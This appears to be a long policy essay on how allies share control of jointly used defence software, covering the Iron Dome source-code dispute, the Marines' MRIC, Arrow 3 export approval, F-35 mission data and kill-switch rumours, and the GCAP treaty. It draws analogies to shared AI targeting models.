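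Press coverage soon simplified the story. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that Israel had "reportedly refused" to hand over the code. The Jerusalem Post's *US military cancels plans to purchase Iron Dome missile defense batteries* relayed the same claim from another Israeli outlet and added that the Army had already received both batteries. Dahlgren (2020), in *US Army Suspends Iron Dome Adoption*, attributed the source-code explanation to Murray himself, though he had not given it at the hearing. Dahlgren noted that Army officials had also cited Iron Dome's lack of a record against advanced cruise missiles.

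Murray's later written answers to the subcommittee confirm the core of the press account, that the Army never received the code it needed, but differ on some details. Murray wrote that the companies were unable to supply the code, not that they refused, and he expected the first battery only by the end of September 2020. He also reported that the Israel Missile Defense Organization, the government body in charge, lacked some of the models the Army wanted, so the government could not have handed over everything on the Army's list immediately, even if it had been willing.

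### Why the Army wanted the code

The Army is building the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), a network meant to let any of its radars guide any of its launchers. For example, a cruise missile might fly behind a ridge that hides it from an Iron Dome radar but not from an American Sentinel radar. In a fully integrated network, IBCS would take the Sentinel's track, pick the best-placed launcher, calculate the intercept and fire a Tamir.

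Murray distinguished this from interoperability, in which systems exchange data so that their crews see the same information and do not both shoot at the same target. With Iron Dome, IBCS could provide only "fire direction", which roughly means assigning the target. The Israeli control centre would still handle "fire control", which means working out the shot in detail. The Army wanted IBCS to do both, partly to avoid maintaining a second command system for decades.

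Doing both meant separating Iron Dome's launcher and Tamir missile from its Israeli radar and control centre. The Army's analysts found that the launcher and missile depended heavily on the radar and control centre, so American engineers would have had to rebuild those functions inside IBCS. They needed the algorithms to do this, and models of the missile's seeker, guidance and fuse to check that a Tamir would still hit its target under new software.

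The Army was also concerned about security, because any program connected to IBCS could provide a way into it, and the Army could not properly check a program without its source code. Tom Karako, a missile-defence specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argued in a Breaking Defense opinion piece that this uncertainty was why the Army would not integrate Iron Dome. The requirement to connect to IBCS also applied to virtually every other air-defence system, including the American Patriot.

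After a meeting in Alabama in September 2019, Israel did supply documents on the system's architecture, diagrams of the order in which its parts exchange messages, and system-level models. An engineer could learn from these how the parts communicate, but not how each one produces its results. That November, Army experts judged integration high-risk.

The hearing record contains no Israeli explanation, but a government in Israel's position would have had good reasons to withhold the source code. An enemy who obtained it could use it to design rockets that evade the interceptors, and Israeli towns depend on the system. Rafael also had commercial secrets to protect in a market full of American competitors. According to C4ISRNET, Henry Obering, a retired general who once ran the US Missile Defense Agency, proposed a compromise in which trusted security officials would handle the integration through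 a technical escrow account, without exposing Israel's designs. This might have worked for a single version of the software, but the officials would have had to repeat the work whenever Rafael changed it.

### The Marine Corps kept the command software American

The Marine Corps tried something less ambitious in a 2019 live-fire test, which Roque describes in *USMC eyeing MRIC prototype decision point, weapon could be fielded by 2025*. According to Murray's written answers, the Marines' own G/ATOR radar tracked the target, and their CAC2S command software sent the track through a security filter to a stand-in for the Israeli control centre. The stand-in calculated the engagement and passed the mission to an Iron Dome launcher.

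| Function | Original Iron Dome | Marine test, 2019 | What the Army wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Israeli | American (G/ATOR) | American (Sentinel and others) |
| Command software | Israeli | American (CAC2S) | American (IBCS) |
| Calculating the intercept | Israeli control centre | Stand-in for the Israeli control centre | American (IBCS) |
| Launcher and interceptor | Israeli | Israeli | Israeli |

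The Marines did not try to replace the calculation in the third row, so they needed the code much less. Four days after Murray's testimony, a Marine spokeswoman told Janes that the Corps had no outstanding cyber concerns and no trouble getting information from the contractor. But Murray pointed out that the Marines' radar had covered one sector without rotating, while the Army needed coverage in every direction, and that merely linking the systems would not get the best performance out of them.

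The resulting Medium-Range Intercept Capability is now entering service. Real Clear Defense's *U.S. Marines Moving Ahead with Israeli Interceptor Technology* (2026) reports that the Marines' 2023 plans called for nearly 2,000 interceptors and 44 launchers fitted with Iron Dome's launch-control electronics. On 30 June 2026, Marines on Guam used the system to shoot down an aerial target, according to Military Times' *US Marines successfully test fire new medium range air defense system* (2026). DefenseScoop's *III MEF integrates MRIC surface-to-air defense system during Pacific exercise* (2026) reports that the Corps requested $233.6 million for the programme in fiscal 2027 and plans to fully equip three batteries within three years.

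In this arrangement a Marine commander gives the order to fire, no Israeli official has to agree, and the United States answers for a mistaken shot. The Marines can inspect the software that presents the target, though probably not everything inside the missile. Israel's remaining leverage is that it could delay interceptors, spare parts or design changes. A factory in Arkansas, run by Rafael and Raytheon's parent company RTX, reduces the risk of delays to the interceptors.

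The Marines could accept an Israeli component they did not fully understand because it operates after an American has chosen the target. An ally's AI targeting model would operate before that choice, and a security filter that blocked malicious code would still let through a badly ranked list of targets.

### Israel's offer and the Army's answer

On 30 May 2023 Moshe Patel, who headed the Israel Missile Defense Organization, announced in Washington that Israel and the United States had solved their problems over sharing information. He said Israel would give the Americans "whatever they need in order to integrate fully" Iron Dome's capability and was willing to connect the U.S. Army's two batteries to IBCS. He did not say explicitly that this included the source code.

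The Army was no longer very interested. Doug Bush, its head of acquisition, replied two days later that the Army had no requirement for the Iron Dome software but was reviewing the question. The Army planned to link the batteries to an existing command system by the end of the year. Janes reported that it had already chosen a launcher from the American company Dynetics over Iron Dome for its permanent system.

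That November, after the Hamas attack on Israel, the Army leased both batteries to Israel for 11 months, with the possibility of a sale. Judson writes in *Israel may buy back Iron Dome air defense batteries* that soldiers had trained with the batteries in Texas and taken one to Guam for a two-week exercise in 2021. Otherwise they had sat at a base in Washington state.

Rafael got another chance in February 2026, when its American subsidiary joined a competition to supply a second interceptor for the Army's new launcher. Breaking Defense's *Rafael joins Lockheed, Boeing-Anduril team for second IFPC Inc 2 interceptor competition* reports that it offered an updated Tamir. Breaking Defense's *Army selects Lockheed, Boeing-Anduril team for next phase in IFPC Inc 2* (2026) reports that in September the Army advanced Lockheed Martin and a Boeing-Anduril team, eliminating Rafael. The Army gave no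 reason, so the result is not evidence that the old dispute still counted against Rafael.

It is unclear how much the missing code mattered. Murray never promised that having it would solve the problem, and the Army did not take up Israel's eventual offer. But that offer came four years after the first contract had stalled. By then the Army had put its money into something else, so withholding the code could no longer give the supplier leverage.

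### Arrow 3: a veto over who may own it

Israel and the United States began developing Arrow 3 together at an earlier stage than they did with Iron Dome. Arrow 3 intercepts ballistic missiles above the atmosphere. Israel Aerospace Industries has worked on it with Boeing since 2008. The 2026 US defence bill included $100 million for it, according to JNS's *US defense spending bill shifts Israel funds from Iron Dome*.

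FDD's *U.S. Green-Lights Israel's Arrow-3 Sale to Germany* (2023) explains that Israel needed the US State Department's approval to sell Arrow 3 to Germany because Israel and the United States had developed the system jointly. The department approved the $3.5 billion sale, Israel's largest defence export at that time, on 17 August 2023. According to SpaceWar, the approval requirement is meant to keep American weapons technology from unauthorised third parties, and some parts of Germany's system would come from American factories.

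This right, known as third-party transfer approval, lets Washington veto a system's transfer to a new owner, but gives it no say over when Germany fires. Such a say would be nearly useless, because a ballistic missile arrives within minutes. The War Zone's *Germany Buying Arrow 3 Missile Defense System Is Israel’s Biggest Weapons Deal* reports that Germany also wants to connect Arrow 3 to NATO's defences. A NATO commander might therefore direct the batteries one day, but that authority would come from Berlin, not from the American export licence.

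A veto over who can own a weapon can still be powerful. The United States could have stopped Germany from getting Arrow, and it would normally have to approve any later transfer from Germany to another country. Because some of Arrow's parts are American, it could also make the system harder to maintain. Israel's similar right over Iron Dome worked against the United States in the dispute over sending the system to Ukraine, although Israel had no say over when the US Army fired its own batteries.

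A supplier can instead control firing through the crew it sends. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, reports that Israel sent the United Arab Emirates Iron Dome batteries and personnel to help operate them during the war with Iran. Any Israelis at the controls could presumably have declined to fire, regardless of who formally gave the orders, a power an export official does not have.

### How far missile defence resembles choosing human targets

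Like an AI targeting system, Iron Dome's software sorts many possible targets under time pressure and selects the few worth intercepting. Its selections also reflect human priorities, because somebody has to decide which area to protect and which rockets to let fall.

Intercepting a rocket and striking a person flagged by software rely on very different evidence. A radar measures a rocket's speed and path, and a computer uses these to predict where it will land. Within a minute or so everyone knows whether the prediction was right. There is no comparable check when software flags a man because of his phone calls and movements. If he was a civilian, the people who approved the strike may never find out. Firing an unnecessary interceptor usually wastes money, although a missed rocket can kill people on the ground, while a strike on someone wrongly put on a target list can kill that person and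 anyone nearby.

A country can more safely accept an ally's software without seeing all the source code if it can test how well the software works. The Marines can fire Tamir interceptors at target drones and count the hits, so they can judge the missile fairly well without reading all its code. To test a model that recommends people as targets, they would need a large set of past cases in which somebody had reliably established who was a fighter. Their ally might not have such a set, or might not share it.

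The contrast is weaker when the target is an aircraft with people on board. *Back to the Future* (Schmidt, 2023) describes the Marine system as a defence against "manned and unmanned aerial threats", so a mistaken identification could kill a crew or a planeload of passengers, as happened with the Iranian airliner in 1988. In the Marines' design, American radar and command software make that identification, and American engineers can examine and correct them without asking Israel.

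## The F-35: who may change the data that identifies threats

When the US Marine Corps adopted parts of Iron Dome, it kept using American software to identify aircraft. Most countries that fly the F-35, an American stealth fighter, depend on engineers in Florida, who write and test the data file that pilots rely on to identify enemy radars. Eight allies helped pay for the F-35's development, which makes it a closer parallel to jointly built AI than Iron Dome is. Some of them have argued with Washington since at least 2006 over who may change the aircraft's software.

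### What the partners paid for

Lockheed Martin builds the F-35, and a Joint Program Office in the Pentagon manages the programme. Each partner country's level depended on how much it paid towards development. The Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Lightning II* (2024) explains that a bigger contribution bought more influence over requirements and design, and more access to the resulting technology. Britain, the only Level 1 partner, committed $2 billion, about 8 per cent of the estimated development cost. Italy ($1 billion) and the Netherlands ($800 million) were at Level 2. Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway and Türkiye joined at Level 3 for between $125 million and $175 million each. Other countries, including Israel and Japan, bought the jet as ordinary customers.

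The levels ended with the development phase, and partners now share costs according to how many jets they plan to buy. *The UK's future relationship with the US* (2025), from the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee, includes two specialists' accounts of what remains of Britain's position. Sophy Antrobus of King's College London said that Britain's early investment still gives it some standing. British factories make 15 per cent of the aircraft, and Britain votes straight after the three American services on the programme's steering groups. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, said that Britain had once planned to order 138 jets and had about 40. Australia had 72, flew them nearly twice as much, and was competing with Britain to be the preferred partner.

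### Britain's quarrel over the source code

Britain's early payments did not get it the source code. In March 2006 The Washington Times (2006) reported that British requests for almost anything linked to American technology could take 20 days or more to approve. British officers said that such delays would severely restrict the F-35's operations. An air force that has just met a new enemy radar needs to start work on it sooner than that.

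On 14 March Lord Drayson, the British minister for defence procurement, took the complaint to the US Congress. FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum* reports that British and Australian officials refused to sign up to the next phase without guaranteed access to the technology they needed to operate and sustain the jets. Britain had considerable bargaining power because it planned to buy 150 aircraft at $104 million each, according to AFP's *Bush Blair resolve dispute over Joint Strike Fighter* (2006).

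On 26 May, Bush and Blair (2006) agreed in *Joint Statement by President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair* that Britain would be able to "successfully operate, upgrade, employ, and maintain" the aircraft, so that the country "retains operational sovereignty". They also agreed to protect the programme's sensitive technologies, and said that officials were still working out the details. The statement does not mention source code.

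Settling those details took until December. Shortly before the deadline, the House of Commons Defence Committee advised the government not to sign without firm guarantees. If none came by the end of the year, it wanted most of the programme's effort and money to go into a "Plan B" aircraft, FlightGlobal reported. Britain had already spent £560 million. Drayson signed on 12 December and said he had received "the necessary assurances" of access to the technology.

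The British defence ministry thought it had won operational sovereignty over the F-35. In FlightGlobal's *Breakthrough as UK signs technology transfer deal*, the ministry defines this as control over the essential aspects of the aircraft, so that Britain can operate it throughout its life at a time of its own choosing. The definition is modest, because a country can choose when to fly a jet and still need another country's help to maintain or modify it.

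Three years later the limits became clear. In November 2009 Jon Schreiber, who ran the programme's international affairs, told Reuters that the United States would keep the source code to itself. "That includes everybody," Schreiber said, in remarks that Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program* reproduces. Partners would instead get upgrades from a "reprogramming facility", for which the Pentagon was considering Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Eglin as Software Central?*

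*US Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements* (Moore, Young, Ito and colleagues, 2010) said that Washington had reopened a dispute that the two leaders had resolved, and warned that other countries would wonder what to expect if America treated its closest ally this way. The British defence ministry, by contrast, said that it had the data it needed at that stage and was confident of receiving more. Both reactions make sense, because the refusal was compatible with the wording of the joint statement but left Britain's promised ability to upgrade the jet dependent on American engineers.

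That dependence affects which weapons Britain's F-35s can carry. Bronk told the Lords that American officials regret that Britain's jets have "only a free-fall bomb" for attacking targets. Britain wants to add two of its own missiles, Meteor and SPEAR 3, but they have to compete with other countries' weapons for a place in the programme's integration work. Washington isn't solely to blame for the wait. Bronk's American sources complained that some British weapons had arrived for testing late or defective. Still, an air force with full control of the software could decide which weapons to integrate first. Britain, Italy and Japan have since begun a fighter programme, partly so that they can modify the aircraft independently.

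### From an unknown radar to a new file

Britain can change the mission data file, which is separate from the source code. *Canada raises flag joining international reprogramming lab team* (King, 2024) describes mission data as the information that lets an aircraft and its crew sense, identify, locate and counter threats by their electronic signals. For example, a British F-35 off northern Norway might pick up a Russian air-defence radar with a new pulse pattern.

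1. **Recording.** The jet's sensors record the signal. A Rivet Joint, a British aircraft that collects electronic intelligence, may record it as well. Britain controls this step, because it decides where its aircraft fly and what they collect.
2. **Analysis.** After landing, the air force sends the data to a laboratory at Eglin. Bronk explained that specialists have to notice the new signal among terabytes of others, work out which radar produced it and where it was, and rule out a decoy. British, Australian and American staff share the laboratory that does this for Britain. For a country with no laboratory, Americans decide whether the change is worth a new file.
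3. **Writing.** Engineers turn the finding into data that will let the jet name the radar, warn the pilot and, ideally, jam that particular signal. Britain and Australia control much of this step for their own jets.
4. **Testing.** The laboratory contains the aircraft's real electronic warfare equipment. Robert Kraus, the American who directed the partner laboratories, says in Aronson's *Italians produce first F-35 MDF* that simulators feed threat signals into this equipment while staff watch what appears on the cockpit screens. The United States controls this step, because its policy requires partners to develop the files on American soil.
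5. **Loading.** The British armed forces upload the file to their jets and try it in flight. They control this step and could presumably go back to the old file if the new one worked badly.
6. **Classification.** On the next flight, the aircraft's software compares the incoming signal with the file and shows the pilot a known radar. Nobody in Florida takes part at that moment. The file determines which name appears, and code that Britain can't rewrite makes the comparison. British commanders and the pilot decide what to do about the radar.

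Speed matters at every step. Bronk said that Russia alone has more than 40 types of military radar and changes them weekly or monthly. American laboratories used to produce new files once or twice a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*. One American squadron has since halved the time it takes to produce the Marine Corps' files. The wing's commander, Colonel Larry Fenner, wanted software that would pick out unfamiliar signals automatically, but had not yet seen a convincing product. Such software would filter signals in the second step, and analysts might never see a signal that it missed.

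The rule about American soil is a policy, not a technical necessity. American specialists developed the mission data for Ukraine's F-16s, an older type of fighter, at a partner country's laboratory, according to the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *Dominate the spectrum*. The wing called this a departure from its standard procedure.

### Who gets how much access

The same wing runs the laboratories for foreign F-35 users. The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *F-35 Partner Support Complex* lists 11 countries that pay the laboratories' full cost but may not run independent tests outside the continental United States. It also states that American citizens must perform certain functions to protect sensitive technology.

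| Country | Who staffs its laboratory | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Its own military, civilian and contract staff | Its own mission data and, through Lockheed Martin, the source code |
| Britain and Australia, with Canada joining | 40 British, 20 Australian and about 30 American staff | Its own mission data, more freely than other partners |
| Norway and Italy | 8 Italian, 7 Norwegian and 35 American staff | Its own mission data, with less access and mostly from American building blocks |
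| Most other users | 40 American staff | Little directly, since Americans prepare its files |
| Israel | Also pays into the American complex | Some of its own software, electronic warfare equipment and weapons |

Britain and Australia fund their laboratory equally, and it has produced files for their jets since June 2018, according to AIN's *UK Australia F-35 Software Lab Opens* (2020). Janes reports that it is meant to let them reprogramme their jets quickly for "sovereign missions". But the laboratory is on an American base, and its commander said in King's *RAF, RAAF reactivate squadron for F-35 reprogramming mission* (2024) that its success "isn't possible without the unwavering support of the U.S." The jets' manufacturer also supplies much of the laboratory's equipment. Shephard Media's *Lockheed Martin to add new F-35 Mission Data Load production line* describes a contract worth up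 to $213.3 million for support and a new production and test line.

Other partners started later and with fewer resources. Norway received an American-made mission data file in October 2017, just before its first jets arrived, according to *53rd Wing delivers F-35 mission data file to Norway*. Italy completed its own first file in 2022, five years after its first specialist came to Eglin. The head of the Italian team said the work would have taken much longer without American training.

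Bronk doubts that most countries should try to maintain their own file. A small air force can't collect enough signals to keep one current, so it is better off with the American file, and he warned the Lords against "chasing meaningless sovereignty". This is persuasive as long as everyone agrees on who the enemy is. Greece, which expects to receive F-35s, might want its file to cover in detail the radars of Türkiye, a rival that is also an American ally. If American engineers write the file, Greece has to persuade them to make those radars a priority.

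Israel was never one of the eight partners, but it has more freedom to modify the aircraft than any of them is known to have. The Congressional Research Service reports that Israel added its own open software system on top of the aircraft's operating system, along with electronic warfare updates and Israeli weapons. The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be ‘Jailbroken’* (2026) describes Israel as the only user with consent to modify certain elements independently. So access doesn't simply follow from paying for development. Israel's independence is still limited, because it helps to fund the American mission data complex and its aircraft contain many American parts.

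Even the Pentagon lacks some of the documents it would like, because it chose to obtain only limited technical data when it set up the programme. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, urged the Pentagon to work out which data rights it owned and which it needed, but by May 2023 it had still not done so. In a joint AI project, a government that wanted to inspect a model might similarly find that its ally's government couldn't show it everything because a company held the rights.

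### The supposed kill switch

In early 2025, as relations between Europe and the Trump administration worsened, a rumour spread on social media that Washington could switch off allied F-35s remotely. Portugal's defence minister said on 13 March that the United States might place limits on "use, maintenance, components". Three days later, Canada's defence minister said his government was examining alternatives to the jet.

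The Joint Program Office answered on 18 March that "there is no kill switch." An article on Lockheed Martin's website reports this denial and says the company pointed to Belgian and Swiss defence officials who had also rejected the idea. Belgium's defence chief said he had no indication that a remote shutdown was possible. All of these sources had an interest in calming the public, since the company and the programme office wanted to keep their customers and the two governments had chosen the aircraft.

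British ministers have addressed Britain's freedom to use the jet rather than who may change its threat data. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, said in 2025 that Britain had "freedom of action" to operate the jet at a time and place of its choosing, according to the UK Defence Journal. When a member of the House of Lords then asked about a switch under American or company control, Coaker (2026), in *F-35 Aircraft*, referred him to an earlier answer by Pollard and repeated that Britain has freedom of action. Lord Coaker added that Britain assesses readiness and risk against national law and the Geneva Convention before it commits the aircraft. Britain therefore accepts legal responsibility for how it uses the jet, including when it relies on data that Americans helped to prepare.

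Bronk told the Lords that, as far as he could tell, the F-35 has no hidden off switch. American forces fly the same aircraft, and an enemy who discovered such a switch could use it against them. This is a better reason to doubt the rumour than any official denial. No public evidence contradicts him, although outsiders can't check the code. Antrobus passed on a Greek academic's argument that the jet runs on about nine million lines of code from many organisations, so an incompetent individual could do damage without any order from Washington.

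In February 2026, Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, told a radio station that if the worst happened, users could alter the F-35's software without permission, much as people "jailbreak" an iPhone. He declined to explain how. The Aviationist wrote that the claim could not be verified and listed several obstacles. The code is long and presumably well protected, and engineers who lack the manufacturer's knowledge might be unable to improve it. A country that tried could also permanently lose access to official updates, and changing the software would not solve a shortage of spare parts.

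### Slow decline is the more realistic danger

Withdrawing American support would affect an F-35 fleet more slowly than a kill switch, but it would require no secret code. If Washington cut off mission data, a jet could still fly and recognise every radar in its last file, but that file would become a little less reliable each time Russia changed a radar. Without American parts and the network that manages maintenance, fewer jets would be fit to fly. Bronk calls this a "soft" kill switch and thinks it could make a fleet very difficult to operate in the medium term.

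The supply system gives smaller partners much less power of this kind. Countries that make F-35 parts deliver them to a shared global pool, which supplies every user. According to The Aviationist, several governments resisted campaigns to stop their parts from reaching Israel because they couldn't choose who received a part once it was in the pool. They could presumably have stopped deliveries altogether, but that would have hurt every user, including themselves.

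Ordinary problems would also make deliberate delay hard to prove. Marine Corps Times reports a GAO finding that only a quarter of F-35s were fully mission capable in fiscal 2025. *F-35 Lightning II*, an assessment by the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, examined a software update that was due in March 2023 and still unreleased at the end of September 2025. The developers had planned three versions of it but had needed at least 13 by then. Testers filed 17 reports of faults, many in functions that had worked before. If Washington ever held back an update for political reasons, it could plausibly blame testing. Britain and Australia might detect such a delay more easily than others, because their staff belong to the joint team that tests the software.

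Bronk thinks Europeans are worrying about the wrong thing, and he would rather prepare for a war in which the United States is willing to send supplies but not to fight. If the United States actively tried to stop Britain from defending itself, Britain would also lose American satellites, electronic warfare support and munitions, and could not fight a serious war anyway. In RUSI's *If there is a ‘kill switch’ in the F-35* (2025), he estimates that full independence would probably take "a decade of vast investment".

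His argument is strong for a complete break between allies but less convincing for a narrow dispute, in which Washington keeps supplying munitions but is slow to approve new data for one operation it dislikes. The ally could still order the mission, but its pilots would face more risk from radars their jets couldn't identify. Its government might then call off the mission even though Washington hadn't forbidden it.

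### What Türkiye's removal cost

The United States has expelled one partner, Türkiye. Türkiye joined at Level 3 and was among the eight countries that the mission data complex was to serve when it opened in 2016, according to Air Force Reserve Command. The United States removed it in July 2019 for acquiring the S-400, a Russian air-defence system that American officials feared Russia could use to study the F-35's stealth.

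Türkiye lost the aircraft and potentially billions of dollars in industrial work, as the Congressional Research Service's *Turkey (Türkiye)* (2026) explains. Türkiye was to have built and overhauled engines. Norway and the Netherlands took over maintenance work, and their new engine facilities opened in 2022 and 2021 respectively. The break also cost the American side more than half a billion dollars in immediate expenses, according to the Quincy Institute. That figure leaves out the loss of a customer and a NATO air force's lack of the jet that many of its allies fly.

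Türkiye has struggled to return to the F-35 program since its removal. In December 2019 Congress banned F-35 transfers to Türkiye. The government can waive the ban only after certifying, among other things, that Türkiye no longer has the Russian S-400 and won't reacquire it. President Trump said in July 2026 that "certainly we would consider" a sale, and Türkiye wants 40 jets. A month later, Semafor's *‘At a standstill’* described the deal as in limbo and reported that some of the president's allies in Congress insisted that Türkiye give up the S-400 first.

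The case is good evidence that shared production doesn't protect a partner from expulsion. It is weaker evidence of what happens to a fleet already in service, because Türkiye had no F-35s at home that could run short of parts or data. A government that relied on the jets would have much more to lose and would probably give way sooner.

### How far mission data resemble an AI model

An AI target recogniser, like a mission data file, goes out of date when the enemy fields something the recogniser's makers have not yet recorded. Judging by the British and Australian laboratory, an ally may not need all the source code to gain useful control. It would have similar control over an AI model if it had the right to retrain the model on national data, with access to the weights, the tools and realistic tests. If it had to do this work on the supplier's premises, it would have the same weakness as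 Britain has at Eglin.

Editing the file is less comparable to editing an AI model. When the jet misidentifies a radar, engineers can trace the error to particular data in the file and correct them. An AI model's weights contain no such entry to correct, and retraining the model on one kind of target can make it worse at recognising another. The difference is one of degree, though, since the F-35's many interacting variables already make its files harder to test than those of older jets, according to the head of the Italian team.

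Mistakes also harm different people. If the file misses a radar, the air force that loaded it may have its own pilot shot down, so it has strong reason to test the file carefully. If an AI recogniser mistakes a civilian lorry for a missile launcher, the victims are civilians on the ground, so the air force using it has less immediate reason to look for such errors.

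## The Global Combat Air Programme: shared ownership by treaty

Britain, Italy and Japan all fly the F-35 and wanted more control over their next fighter. In December 2022 they agreed to develop it together as the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), and a year later they signed a treaty to run the project as equals. Because they are equal partners and want AI in the aircraft, GCAP is a closer match for jointly built targeting software than a project that one state dominates. The aircraft does not exist yet and its software is only planned, so the programme can show what allies agree on paper and what they quarrel about before anything flies, but not how they would behave in a war.

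### The aircraft and the companies

GCAP grew out of Tempest, a project Britain launched in 2018. *The New Partnership among Italy, Japan and the UK* (Marrone 2025), a study from a Rome research institute, explains why Italy and Japan joined. The F-35's "black boxes", parts whose workings the Americans kept secret, had frustrated the Italians. Japan had depended on the United States for an earlier fighter, the F-2, and in 2018 it turned down a Lockheed Martin design because the company would disclose too little of the technology. Britain, too, had long quarrelled over the F-35's source code.

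Edgewing, a joint venture, is designing the aircraft. BAE Systems of Britain, Leonardo of Italy and the Japanese company JAIEC each own 33.3 per cent of it, according to BAE Systems' *Global Combat Air Programme*, which gives 2035 as the target for entering service. In July 2026 the three governments awarded a £4.6 billion development contract (Kington, 2026, *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet*). Britain produced its funding on the day the programme's cash was due to run out (Kington, 2026, *UK defense plan to unlock fresh GCAP contract before Farnborough Airshow*). Edgewing opened its first engineering site, in Turin, in October, and West (2026), in *Edgewing opens first GCAP engineering site in Turin*, expected British and Japanese sites within months.

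The plans give AI a large part in data fusion. Marrone reports a goal of processing information six times faster than current aircraft. The pilot would also work with uncrewed combat aircraft, which the partners call adjuncts. Leonardo, its British arm, Mitsubishi Electric and Italy's ELT Group are to supply the sensing and communications systems, according to Leonardo's *GCAP's ISANKE & ICS domain partners welcome three-nation treaty* (2023). Jennings's *DSEI 2025* (2025) reports that each country will fly its own test aircraft to try out the electronics. The partners have not made public how far the software would go in ranking or recommending targets, and the engineers may not have decided.

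### What the treaty settles

The three defence ministers and Japan's foreign minister signed the treaty in Tokyo on 14 December 2023. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Convention on the Establishment of the Global Combat Air Programme* (2024) contains the text, which creates an organisation made up of a Steering Committee and an agency based in Britain. Each country sends the same number of representatives to the committee, which sets the direction. The agency manages the work and places the contracts. Italy's parliament completed its ratification in November 2024, after Japan and Britain (Jennings, *Italy joins Japan, UK in ratifying GCAP treaty*).

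**Voting.** All three countries must agree before the organisation can open membership talks with another country, admit a new member, amend the treaty or dissolve itself. For most other matters, Article 7 leaves the decision process to "a further arrangement" between the governments, a phrase the treaty uses nearly twenty times. So the text does not show whether Britain and Japan could outvote Italy on what the fusion software should do, a question that matters more for targeting than the membership rules do.

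No article of the treaty deals with intellectual property or source code, so the partners have to divide these rights in contracts and further arrangements. Joint projects often stall at this stage. In published evidence to the UK House of Commons Defence Committee, a specialist said that companies in past programmes had struggled to agree on intellectual property.

**Access to technical data.** Article 5 commits the partners to support transfers to one another "to the maximum extent possible", subject to their laws and to "the direct interests of national security". It covers only items and information "generated within the GCAP". If British engineers had developed a radar technique before the programme began, Britain could presumably withhold it from Italy without breaching this article. National auditors may read the agency's documents on activities involving their country, provided they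 protect the other partners' information. This right exists so that they can report to their parliaments, so it would be of little use to an engineer who wanted to test a model.

**Exports.** A partner that wants to sell the aircraft abroad can expect the others' support, with the same exceptions for law and national security. If any partner has concerns, all three must hold "high-level consultations". When the House of Lords considered the convention, a member asked what would happen if one partner banned arms exports to the customer (Parallel Parliament). The convention has no rule for settling the matter if the partners still disagree. A partner could probably stop the sale by refusing to license its own parts, much as Washington could have stopped Israel's sale of Arrow 3 to Germany.

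**Withdrawal.** A country that wants to leave must first consult the others and then give written notice, which normally takes effect after 12 months. It must meet its commitments until then, and its duties on costs, legal claims and classified information continue afterwards. Marrone thinks the treaty makes leaving politically and legally difficult, although it contains no financial commitments. The treaty also does not specify what a departing country may take with it, so Italy, for example, might leave with a working copy of the software and the right to change it, or with neither.

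The convention contains no procedure for expelling a member. If Britain and Japan wanted to remove Italy, as the United States removed Türkiye from the F-35 programme, they would have to get Italy's consent to amend the treaty, or withdraw and start again. The equal partners are therefore better protected against expulsion than Türkiye was, but they have no judge to settle lesser disputes, because Article 57 provides only for consultation when governments disagree about what the convention means.

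### What freedom to modify would mean in practice

The partners say they want "freedom of action", a phrase British ministers also use about the F-35, and "freedom of modification", which means being able to change the aircraft without another partner's permission. Marrone equates the combination with full operational and technological sovereignty over the core aircraft. The journalist Tony Osborne told the Commons committee that the new aircraft should also be easier to upgrade in stages.

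The convention mentions freedom of action in its preamble but never mentions freedom of modification. The nearest provision, in Article 12, lets the agency place contracts for something that only one or two of the countries want.

The partners have not published a list of the changes each could make alone, so the table below is an estimate. It is based on experience with the F-35 and on the partners' plan for an open architecture, in which new parts connect through agreed interfaces.

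| Change | What one country could probably do alone | What it would still need from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Add a new enemy radar to the threat data | Write, test and load the data at home | The tools and a realistic test laboratory |
| Add a national missile | Connect it through the agreed interface | Data on the airframe, to show that the missile releases safely |
| Retrain the AI that fuses sensor data | Train and test it on national data | The model weights, and notice of changes in the next common version |
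| Change how jets exchange data with partners' drones | Very little | Agreement, because both ends must match |
| Change the flight-control software | Very little | Edgewing's engineers and safety analysis |

Certification would limit a partner's freedom even where the interface is open. If Japan wanted its jets to carry a Japanese anti-ship missile, Japanese authorities would decide whether the modified jet was safe to fly, because the convention leaves airworthiness rules to each country and gives the agency a coordinating role. But they would need Edgewing's data to decide. Leonardo has described Edgewing as the aircraft's design authority for life, and according to Japan.co.jp (2026), this status determines who knows the aircraft well enough to modify, certify and upgrade it decades later. Japan would be in a better position than an F-35 customer asking Lockheed Martin for data, since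 it has a third of Edgewing. It would still depend on British and Italian engineers for any parts of the aircraft its own engineers had not worked on.

Common updates are a less obvious constraint. Italy might retrain the fusion model to distinguish mobile missile launchers from lorries in Mediterranean ports. If Edgewing then issued a common version that handled radar data differently, Italy would have to repeat much of the training and testing, or stay on the old version without the improvements. Each change a country makes on its own makes the next common update more expensive to adopt. A country could therefore have every legal right to modify its software and still decide not to because of the cost.

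Marrone explains that Edgewing will oversee the core technologies, while national companies will handle some others separately so that each country keeps its freedom of action and modification. This could prevent Italy and Japan from seeing how Britain's separately developed technologies work.

### Italy's complaint against Britain

Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, said in April 2025 that this was already happening. He told Amante and Balmer of Reuters that Italy had "totally" broken down its "barriers of selfishness" and Japan "almost totally", but that Britain was much more reluctant. He did not name any technology Britain was withholding. The British defence ministry responded by stressing how collaborative the programme was, according to the news summary *Italy Criticizes UK for Withholding Tech in Global Combat Air Program*.

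In January 2026, Kington (2026) asked Crosetto whether anything had changed. "They don't want to do it," Crosetto answered. He called it "madness" not to share technology with allies at such a time. He had ordered Leonardo to share its technology and hoped the others would follow.

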